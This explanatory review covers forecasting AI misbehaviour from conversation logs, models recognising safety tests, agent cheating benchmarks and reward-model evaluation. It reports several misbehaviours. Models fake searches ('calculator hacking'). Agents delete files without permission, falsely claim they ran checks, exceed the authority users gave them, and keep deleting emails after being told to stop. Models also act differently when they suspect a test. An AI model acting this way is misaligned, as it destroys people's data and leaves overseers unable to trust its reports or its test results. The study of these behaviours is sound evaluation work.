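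The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their audit would have detected it before release. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

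To test whether the prompts had caused such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond to two sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, one from its own users and one from users of GPT-5.2. The rates for the two sets never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. User prompts are therefore not enough for an accurate forecast if the simulated environment doesn't let the model do what it could do in the real product.

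This problem grows when models work as agents, because their tools depend on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses in sessions from OpenAI's own programmers. They then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first. Once the imitating model had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and other aids, the judge chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

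The accuracy of the forecasts is also weak evidence that the judge was accurate. If OpenAI's judge overlooked certain failures, it would overlook them both before and after the release, and the forecast would look accurate even though both failure rates were too low. The judge was a version of GPT-5 that graded models from its own family, and in September 2026 Arena reported that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

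Sampling random conversations is also a poor way to find very rare failures. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues therefore want to keep tests that deliberately provoke failures.

### Forecasts from a public log

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with the same models and judge, but used 100,000 random WildChat conversations for each of three models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less.

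These conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and what people ask has changed since. The result is good enough to show which failures are common and which are rare, but it's a weak basis for choosing between two models. It may be even weaker for models not made by OpenAI, because WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When the judge didn't see this reasoning, the average error for dishonest and unwanted actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

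### Models that recognise tests

Authored safety tests have a further weakness if models can tell that they are tests, because a model might behave well only while it believes someone is checking. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which measure whether models act as their developers and users intend. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by a researcher who had studied OpenAI's models, reports that the rate of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model during one long training run.

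Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 recognises different tests. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone will check or score its behaviour.

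| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Model states that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
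| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Scheming means secretly pursuing one's own goal, and reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating. The simulation closely resembled real use on all three measures, while the model recognised nearly every conventional test. The model usually relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py. SWE-Bench's tasks come from real bug reports, so realistic content is not enough to stop a model from recognising a test by its format.

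Most of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests seem to have come from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Real user prompts can therefore look like tests, and such prompts are probably more common in sets from Arena, where many visitors come to test models, than in sets from ChatGPT.

When asked, the model identified almost every AIME problem as a test, but it rarely thought unprompted about how its answers would be scored. Metagaming was far more common in the tests for scheming and reward hacking. Part of that difference must come from the situations in the tests. A test for reward hacking may set an impossible programming task, for example, which gives a model more reason to think about the scoring than a request for a recipe does. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompts. Isolating it would have required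 the same tempting situations in real conversations.

The case for real prompts is strongest for behaviour that a model might hide. A refusal to cheat is weaker evidence if the model suspected a test, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong either way. Simulations reduce this problem, but Anthropic cautions that they never perfectly replicate real use and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

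### Arena's Alignment Index and Gray Swan's tracker

Arena can examine what models did in its users' own sessions, so it doesn't need to simulate real use. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes, which matters because voters can miss errors in the responses they prefer. In October it published the Alignment Index, which covers 27 models in about 90,000 Agent Mode sessions. In some of these sessions, models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. Arena reports that newer generations did better and lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers.

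The security company Gray Swan uses authored tasks instead. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports results from 17 benchmarks that the company's researchers write and keep private. The reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each model attempts every version of a scenario five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

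Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, someone asks the agent to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are among Arena's highest-scoring models, and Gray Swan tested both:

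| | Arena's Alignment Index | Gray Swan's test for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users' own tasks | 25 scenarios written by researchers |
| Behaviour measured | Failures in ordinary work, including unauthorised actions and false claims about checks | Cheating on the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Among the highest scores | Cheated in 4.1% of runs |
| Grok 4.7 | Among the highest scores | Cheated in 50.9% of runs |

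In Gray Swan's test, only one of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more often than Grok 4.7. The test used 25 scenarios, so the confidence intervals are wide, but chance can't explain the gap between Grok and Claude. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs only from 1.2% to 7.8%.

The two results can both be right, because the tests measure overlapping but different things. Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat, while many of Arena's users ask for things that offer no useful shortcut, such as a summary of web pages. Suppose that 2% of users' tasks offer a useful shortcut and that the models take it as often as they do in Gray Swan's test. Grok would then cheat in about 1% of all sessions and Claude in about 0.1%. An index that also counts more common failures could easily give them similar scores.

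The labels may also contribute. Gray Swan's researchers know where the shortcut is in each scenario and can check whether the agent took it. In a user's session, a person or model first has to detect the cheating, which is difficult because a successful cheat looks like a finished task. If Arena's graders miss many such cases, its index will favour models whose cheating is hard to detect.

User reports give some support to the idea that cheating is a small part of what goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about agents from public posts and uses a language model to sort them into categories that can overlap. Of 3,607 incidents, 43.4% involved an agent doing more than the user wanted, 17.2% involved destructive actions and 6.0% involved reward hacking. Nobody has verified these reports, and people can only report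 the cheating they notice. The categories are also narrower than Gray Swan's, and Gray Swan's example of the deleted file would probably count here as a destructive action.

Arena and Gray Swan agree that newer models behave better. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. Both organisations sell evaluations to AI developers, though Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself.

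Arena's index is the more useful result for someone who wants an agent for varied everyday tasks. But Grok's 50.9% should worry anyone who plans to give an agent a numerical target and leave it unsupervised, because that job resembles Gray Swan's scenarios more than a typical Arena session.

Researchers have also used test tasks to measure unauthorised actions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, in which agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. Exceeding authority is closer to what Arena counts than Gray Swan's definition of cheating is, but the rate still depends on how many of the tasks give agents a reason to overstep.

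A test can also miss failures if it is smaller or simpler than the real job. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost the instruction to wait while condensing the messages to fit its working memory. It began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. To reveal the problem, the test needed an inbox as large as her real one. A more realistic prompt would not have helped, because her request was genuine in both cases.

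## How well reward models predict real users' votes

A reward model replaces people's judgments during training, so its developers need to know how well it predicts those judgments. The same reward model can score 95% on one test and 64% on another. The tests differ in their prompts, responses and labels, and the labels probably explain more of this gap than the prompts do.

### Three tests and their ingredients

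*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts in four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Most are authored prompts from existing test sets, including AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Each prompt has a good response and a bad one, and the reward model passes if it gives the good one a higher score. The researchers chose pairs in which one response is better for a checkable reason. In the coding tasks, the bad response contains a bug. In part of the chat section, the good response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the bad one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model.

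Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took both prompts and labels from Chatbot Arena. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 battles between 20 leading models, with votes from 6,120 people. They sampled the battles so that each model appeared about equally often, then removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. A little over half the prompts are in English, and the rest are in more than 120 other languages. A reward model scores both responses in a battle, and its accuracy is the share of non-tied votes it predicts correctly.

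RewardBench 2 combines user prompts with labels for correctness. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are user prompts from unpublished WildChat conversations. The safety prompts come from an existing dataset, and Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts for a small section where each question has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Outside that section, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one above all three.

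| | RewardBench | PPE votes | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly authored, from earlier tests | Arena users' | About 70% WildChat users' |
| Responses | One good, one bad, often very different in quality | Two, from 20 leading models | Usually one right, three wrong |
| Labels | Checked or built in by the researchers | One user's vote | Correctness, safety or relevance |
| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

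### Comparing RewardBench with the votes

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of ten reward models on both RewardBench and PPE's votes. Two are the paper's own WildReward models, trained on signs of satisfaction in users' follow-up messages. The table's last column gives the squared difference between each model's two ranks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Rank | PPE votes | Rank | Squared difference |
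|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 1 | 64.2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 2 | 63.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9 | 3 | 64.2 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 4 | 62.2 | 6 | 4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 5 | 60.6 | 9 | 16 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 6 | 61.0 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 7 | 59.2 | 10 | 9 |
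| WildReward-8B | 86.0 | 8 | 62.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 84.8 | 9 | 64.6 | 1 | 64 |
| WildReward-4B | 83.6 | 10 | 61.6 | 7 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 121.5, so the Spearman correlation for the ten models is 1 − 6 × 121.5 / (10 × 99), or 0.26. INF-ORM leads Athene-RM-8B by more than 10 points on RewardBench, but the two predict users' votes about equally well.

This correlation is very uncertain because it covers only ten models. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.45 to 0.77. Athene-RM-8B alone accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the correlation is 0.64, and without the two WildReward models as well, it is 0.90 over the remaining seven.

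Leaving out models after seeing their results makes the agreement look better than it is. Still, all three of these models rank at least three places higher on the votes than on RewardBench, and all three have some connection to real user data. The WildReward models learned from real conversations, and four of Athene's seven listed authors also worked on PPE, so they knew Arena's data well. RewardBench may therefore order conventional reward models roughly as voters would but underrate those that have learned what chatbot users like. Three models are too few to confirm this.

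The table also can't show whether the prompts matter, because RewardBench and PPE differ in their prompts, responses and labels, and any of these could have changed the ranking. Isolating the effect of the prompts would require collecting users' votes on authored prompts, with responses from the same 20 models. No published test has done this.

### Why votes are hard to predict

When Frick and colleagues published PPE, several judge models combined had the best score on the votes, 68.6%. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, scored 66.6%. These scores are much lower than those on RewardBench, but each vote is one person's choice, and other people might have chosen differently.

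If 69 out of 100 voters prefer response A and 31 prefer response B, a reward model that picks A will match 69% of their votes, and no model given only the two responses can do better. If voters were split like this on every pair, two voters chosen at random would agree on only 57% of pairs (0.69² + 0.31²).

PPE has only one vote per pair, so it can't show how evenly voters are split on each pair. But disagreement is probably common, since Lushtaku and colleagues' labels often differed from Arena's votes. PPE's responses also come from 20 strong models, so many pairs must be close in quality.

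The best score of 2024 was probably still below the limit. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer reward models on PPE's roughly 1,200 Chinese battles, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6%. They had first marked obvious labelling errors using judge models and human reviewers, which could make the remaining votes easier to predict. But seven older reward models averaged 63.2% on this subset and 62.1% on all of PPE's votes, so the cleaning and the language explain little of the improvement. Newer reward models may, however, have trained on PPE's public votes, a risk that Frick and colleagues warned about.

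Jia and colleagues' own system, in which a judge model writes criteria for each pair of responses and then applies them, scored 82.3% on the Chinese battles. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 79.6%, because the system marked 20.1% of the pairs as too close to decide, while a reward model has to choose every time. If those pairs had counted as errors, the system could have scored no higher than 79.9%.

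The scores are so close together that small differences between reward models could be due to chance. If a third of PPE's votes are ties, about 10,700 remain. If two reward models choose differently on a quarter of those pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.25 / 10,700), or about 0.5 points. One model must then lead by about 1 point for us to say with 95% confidence that it is better. The ten models in Peng and colleagues' table are spread over 5.4 points, so PPE has enough votes to distinguish the best from the worst but not to put the top three in order.

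### What a high score on the votes rewards

In Frick and colleagues' test, a baseline that prefers the longer response predicted 59.8% of the votes. Five of the 13 trained reward models did worse, two of them by more than 2 percentage points. ArmoRM, which had the highest score in the RewardBench paper, beat the baseline by less than 1 point.

Some reward models seem to do well partly because they favor longer responses, as voters do. Starling-RM-34B predicted 62.9% of all votes but only 39.2% of those in which the shorter response won. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward predicted the most votes in those battles, 62.7%, but its overall accuracy was 59.3%, slightly below the baseline's. As with Arena's style control, the data can't separate a preference for length from real differences in quality. A developer who wants short, accurate answers might reasonably prefer the Nemotron model despite its lower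 overall accuracy.

The type of prompt made little difference to accuracy. Athene-RM-70B predicted 66.4% of votes on hard prompts, 66.9% on easy ones and 66.9% on coding. Filtering for difficulty would therefore hardly change this reward model's accuracy, although it greatly improved Arena-Hard's ranking of chatbots. Mathematics was the main exception for judge models. The best combination of judges predicted 73.6% of votes on mathematics, perhaps because a judge can work through the problem before choosing. Athene-RM-8B did slightly worse on mathematics than on the votes as a whole.

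A reward model that predicts single votes poorly can still rank chatbots well. Frick and colleagues used each reward model's choices to rank the 20 chatbots and compared the result with the voters' ranking. The first version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy on single votes, 56.6%, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters'. InternLM2-7B-Reward predicted 62.1% of the votes but reached a correlation of only 0.76. As with judge models, random mistakes largely cancel out in a ranking, but a consistent preference for certain chatbots distorts it.

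PPE's second part uses authored prompts from five existing tests, such as MATH and IFEval, whose answers a program can check. Nine reward models have scores on both parts, and the correlation between their rankings is about 0.4. OffsetBias came second on correct answers and eighth on votes. Here too, the prompts, responses and labels all differ between the two parts.

### Labels from paid raters

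Scores are also low on authored prompts when the labels are people's preferences. RewardBench originally included four older preference datasets in addition to its four main sections. The two largest are OpenAI's summary comparisons, with 9,000 pairs, and the helpfulness data from Anthropic's crowdworkers, with 6,192.

Eight of the top 20 models in the RewardBench paper were conventional reward models. Their average accuracy on the older datasets ranged only from 71.4% to 75.3%, while their overall scores ranged from 76.9 to 89.0. RM-Mistral-7B had the highest accuracy on the older datasets and an overall score of 79.3. ArmoRM, which came first overall, scored 74.3% on the older datasets. The accuracies on the older datasets are simple averages of four very different sets, one with just 221 pairs, so they don't give the accuracy on Anthropic's data alone.

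Lambert and colleagues gave the older datasets half the weight of a main section in the overall score, partly because their labels are noisy. ArmoRM scored 74.3 on these datasets, but its overall score is (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0. This weighting therefore hides much of the difficulty of predicting people's preferences.

Chat models trained with DPO did far worse on the older datasets when Lambert and colleagues used them as reward models. The largest Tülu 2 model chose correctly in 97.5% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs but only 52.8% of the older ones, hardly better than guessing. Some conventional reward models had an advantage on the older datasets because they had trained on other parts of them. But the Starling models hadn't, and Starling-RM-34B still reached 71.4%.

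Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on reward models' accuracy on such datasets at 60% to 70%, because raters often disagree. That may be too low, because a model that always predicted the majority's choice could match a random rater more often than two raters match each other. For example, Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. If any two raters agreed that often, and raters divided in the same proportions on every pair of responses, the majority's choice would match a random rater's about 75% of the time.

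People don't always agree with RewardBench's checked labels either. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators to compare 200 pairs from RewardBench and from their own benchmark. The annotators agreed with RewardBench's labels 74.8% of the time on helpfulness pairs and 89.1% of the time on harmlessness pairs. A reward model that scores 95 on RewardBench therefore matches the labels more often than these people did. The annotators may sometimes have missed errors that the researchers who built RewardBench knew about because they had chosen or created the bad responses themselves. Users could miss the same errors, so a reward model that detects them might be more useful for training but worse at predicting votes.

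Different groups of raters may also want different things. *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites a paper on this problem, *What's in my human feedback?* by Movva, Milli, Min and Pierson (2025), which presents a method for learning human-readable descriptions of preference datasets. Accuracy alone can't reveal such differences, because two reward models could each predict 65% of the labels in a dataset, one by recognising correct answers and the other by recognising a popular style.

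### User prompts without users' votes

RewardBench 2 uses prompts from users, but its labels still depend mainly on correctness. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench. INF-ORM, for instance, fell from 95.1 to 76.5. The user prompts may not explain the drop, because the format, the responses and the difficulty changed too.

Part of the drop comes from the new format, in which a reward model must score the right response above three wrong ones instead of one. If it has a 95.1% chance of getting each comparison right, and the comparisons are independent, it will get all three right 86.0% of the time (0.951³). The new format alone could then lower INF-ORM's score by 9 points, about half of its drop. The actual effect is probably smaller, because a reward model that underrates the right response tends to score it below several wrong ones at once.

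RMB measures the effect of the format more directly, because it uses both formats with the same kinds of prompts, responses and labels. Zhou and colleagues selected about 3,200 prompts, mainly from WildChat, and collected responses from 14 models. GPT-4 Turbo listed the features of a good answer to each prompt and graded every response on a five-point scale. Reward models scored about 18 points lower on average when they had to rank the best response above at least two others than when they judged simple pairs. They were right on about three quarters of the simple pairs, so the harder format is likely to lower their scores more than it would for a model that is right on 95% of them.

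Seven of the reward models in Peng and colleagues' table also have published scores on RewardBench 2. For these seven, the correlation with PPE's votes is 0.88 for RewardBench 2 and 0.90 for RewardBench. RewardBench 2's change to user prompts therefore didn't bring its ranking closer to the voters', though a moderate improvement could easily be missed with only seven models. The seven also don't include Athene-RM-8B or the WildReward models, on which RewardBench and the votes disagreed most.

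Reward models with nearly equal scores on RewardBench 2 can also differ greatly in how well they predict votes. The two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 75.8 and 75.3 on RewardBench 2, but 56.6% and 63.6% on PPE's votes. The second version must have learned something about voters' preferences that RewardBench 2 doesn't measure.

RMB's results are harder to compare with the votes. Seven reward models appear in both RMB and PPE, and the correlation between their overall RMB scores and their accuracy on the votes is 0.93. The correlation falls to 0.18 with only RMB's helpfulness pairs, which resemble Arena's battles more closely. Neither correlation is reliable, because four of the seven models have accuracies within 1 point of one another on the votes, so their order is largely chance.

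RMB's overall score is a questionable summary because it averages two abilities that tend to conflict. Among the top ten models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. GPT-4o ranked first overall, but it may have benefited from the labels, since another GPT-4 model had graded the responses.

### Reward models that overrate particular chatbots

A reward model can predict individual preferences reasonably well and still consistently score particular chatbots too high or too low. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score many chatbots' responses to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Chatbots with higher Arena scores generally received higher rewards, but some received much higher rewards than their Arena scores would suggest, especially a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO. The overrated chatbots had all been trained on preferences,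 which may have taught them to produce features that reward models score highly.

Zhu and colleagues measure the mismatch between a reward model and Arena by comparing two win rates for a pair of chatbots, one implied by the chatbots' Arena scores and the other by the reward model's scores for their responses. The mismatch is the difference between the two win rates, divided by the larger of the Arena win rate and the Arena loss rate. If the Arena scores imply that a chatbot should win 40% of the time and the reward model's scores imply 78%, the mismatch is 0.38 / 0.60, or 0.63. For the SimPO model and GPT-4o mini, the five reward models had mismatches from 0.16 to 0.64.

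However, the rewards are for responses to AlpacaEval's prompts, which are mostly authored, while the Arena scores come from users' own prompts. Zhu and colleagues justify the comparison by citing AlpacaEval's high correlation with Arena, but Liu and colleagues found a much lower correlation for newer models. Like the SimPO version of Llama 3 8B, the SimPO version of Gemma may be better at AlpacaEval's tasks than at what Arena's users ask. If so, the reward models overrated it less than the mismatch suggests. Scoring its responses to Arena prompts would show whether this is the case.

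Zhu and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by adding a constant to all the overrated chatbot's rewards. They chose the constant to make the chatbot's win rate match Arena's. They then used the adjusted rewards to relabel pairs of responses to 20,000 prompts, and trained the reward model further on the new labels. The five reward models improved by an average of 0.7 points on RM-Bench, a test with checked labels that includes misleading differences in style. The largest gain was a Skywork model's 5.2 points on the chat section, while the reward model with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse. Further training on the same pairs without the adjustment changed little, so the gains came from the new labels.

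### A test on production queries

Arena's voters are not typical of all chatbot users, so a reward model that scores well on PPE may not predict other users' preferences well. Jia and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen applications, took 1,000 questions and 1,000 writing requests from users in their production logs. They collected two responses to each from different models, and human evaluators, rather than the users as in PPE, chose the better one. The table also gives each reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's Chinese battles.

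| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese | Production questions | Production writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 76.7 | 68.7 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 65.7 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 66.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.5 | 43.3 | 59.1 | 29.7 |
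| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 77.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 66.5 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64.8 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 79.1 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 56.3 | 69.4 | 67.8 | 60.3 |

The votes' ranking of the nine reward models predicted the ranking on production questions better than RewardBench 2 did, with a correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.15. Much of the difference comes from InternLM2-20B-Reward, which is last on RewardBench 2 but first on the production questions. Neither test predicted the ranking on writing well, with correlations of 0.20 for the votes and 0.03 for RewardBench 2.

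With only nine reward models, even the correlation of 0.82 has a rough 95% interval from 0.3 to 0.96. Jia and colleagues describe the evaluation as unfinished and draw no conclusions from it. Most of the production queries are probably in Chinese, which may favour PPE's Chinese battles over RewardBench 2 for reasons unrelated to who wrote the prompts.

The two production sets also rank reward models differently. The correlation between the rankings on questions and on writing is −0.23, even though both sets use prompts from the same company's users and labels from human evaluators. In the most extreme case, LDL-Reward scored 72.5 on RewardBench 2 but agreed with the evaluators on only 29.7% of the writing pairs, so reversing its choices would have produced much higher agreement. A reward model's score on one set of user prompts can thus be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, if the users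 want a different kind of help.

The top scores on RewardBench 2 have kept rising. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the original 2025 results with 84.1, ahead of much larger judge models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 79.5. In Jia and colleagues' 2026 comparison, their system, which uses an unmodified Qwen3 model as the judge, came first with 90.7. It also beat all nine reward models in the production tests, with 74.4% on questions and 82.9% on writing. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, a model trained to reason before it judges, scored 73.1% and 84.3%, so the advantage on real queries may belong more to judges that write out their reasoning than to this system.

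## Which reward model tests predict the model that gets trained

Developers test reward models mainly to choose one for training. The most direct way to compare them is to train a language model with each and have people judge the results, but this costs too much to do routinely. Frick and colleagues did it with nine reward models to find out which cheaper tests would have predicted the outcome.

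### Nine reward models, one language model

They picked popular general-purpose reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each one to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model from Meta. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Arena users. The other 1,000 came from MATH and from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The procedure was the same for every reward model:

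1. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, at varying levels of randomness so that they differed more.
2. The reward model scored all 16, and its favourite became the chosen response in a preference pair.
3. The rejected response came from a random position in the reward model's ranking. This position was the same for all nine reward models.
4. DPO trained a copy of Llama on the resulting 8,000 pairs.

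All nine copies learned from the same prompts and pool of responses, so only the labels differed. From 10 to 16 September 2024, Arena's users cast 12,190 blind votes comparing the copies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models.

The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on PPE's user votes and on MATH, where it had to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's votes | Accuracy on MATH | Arena score of the trained copy | 95% interval |
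|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 79% | 1,216 | 1,206–1,226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 71% | 1,209 | 1,199–1,219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 73% | 1,204 | 1,194–1,212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 68% | 1,200 | 1,191–1,209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 71% | 1,189 | 1,181–1,198 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B as released) | – | – | 1,178 | 1,168–1,187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 70% | 1,176 | 1,166–1,185 |
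| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 63% | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 70% | 1,173 | 1,163–1,182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 65% | 1,172 | 1,163–1,180 |

The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B gained 38 points, enough to beat the original model about 55% of the time. It finished only 12 points behind Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times its size, and their intervals overlapped. Four reward models produced copies that scored slightly below the original, but the copies' intervals overlapped with the original's. These copies may not be worse, but the training didn't noticeably help them. One of the four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the experiment.

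### What predicted the votes

Accuracy on PPE's user votes best predicted the Arena scores of the trained copies. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, but the figures in the table give 0.71, so the 0.77 may come from a subset of the votes, such as those on hard prompts.

The training results had almost no correlation with how well a reward model reproduced the voters' ranking of PPE's 20 chatbots. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked chatbots well but predicted single votes poorly, and the copy of Llama trained with it scored below the original. The copy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which was good at predicting single votes but poor at ranking chatbots, gained 26 points.

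The likely reason is that the two tasks require different abilities. A reward model can rank chatbots correctly by recognising features common in strong chatbots' responses. In training, all 16 responses to a prompt came from the same model, so those features helped less. The reward model had to pick the best of 16 similar responses, and every mistake went into the training data.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. Of the four reward models here that also appear in Peng and colleagues' comparison, Athene-RM-8B had the lowest RewardBench score, 84.8, and produced the best copy. ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B both scored above 90 and produced the two weakest copies of the four. All nine reward models came from the upper part of RewardBench's ranking, where differences are small and chance matters more, so this doesn't show that a high RewardBench score is harmful.

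Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own.

A reward model's weakest areas seem to predict the trained model's performance better than its average does. Frick and colleagues converted the accuracies on six kinds of votes, including those on coding, mathematics and easy prompts, to a common scale. When they judged each reward model by a figure near the bottom of its six results instead of by the average, the correlation with the trained models' performance rose to as much as 0.80. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward tied for third place on prompts with detailed instructions but came eighth on coding, and the copy of Llama trained with it finished last.

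Such a weakness can do damage because training reinforces whatever the reward model favours. If it scores faulty programs above working ones, the language model learns from the coding prompts to write faulty programs, and good labels on other subjects don't correct this. But an increase from 0.77 to 0.80 is tiny for nine reward models, and Frick and colleagues found the best cut-off by trying many. Most of their other measures also predicted the results better when they used low figures, but this adds only modest support because all the measures come from the same nine copies.

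### How strong the evidence is

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which had the highest accuracy and produced the best copies. Without them, the correlation in the table falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Dropping the two best results weakens most correlations, but Athene and PPE also share authors. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the Athene models suit Arena's users than that PPE can rank reward models in general.

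Authored prompts predicted the Arena scores about as well as user prompts did. Accuracy on MATH has a correlation of 0.75 with the scores, slightly higher than the correlation for accuracy on the user votes. MATH had the highest correlation of PPE's five tests with checkable answers, which may be partly luck, and average accuracy over the five has a correlation of only 0.60. With so few reward models, the differences between these correlations are not reliable.

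The training prompts and the votes in PPE came from the same pool of 50,000 Arena battles, and Arena's users also judged the trained copies. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that when human approval is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate the language model trained with it, the same failures can affect both. Voters who overlook a confident error in PPE's data would probably overlook it in a trained copy's response too. The correlation would then be high even if training had made the model less accurate.

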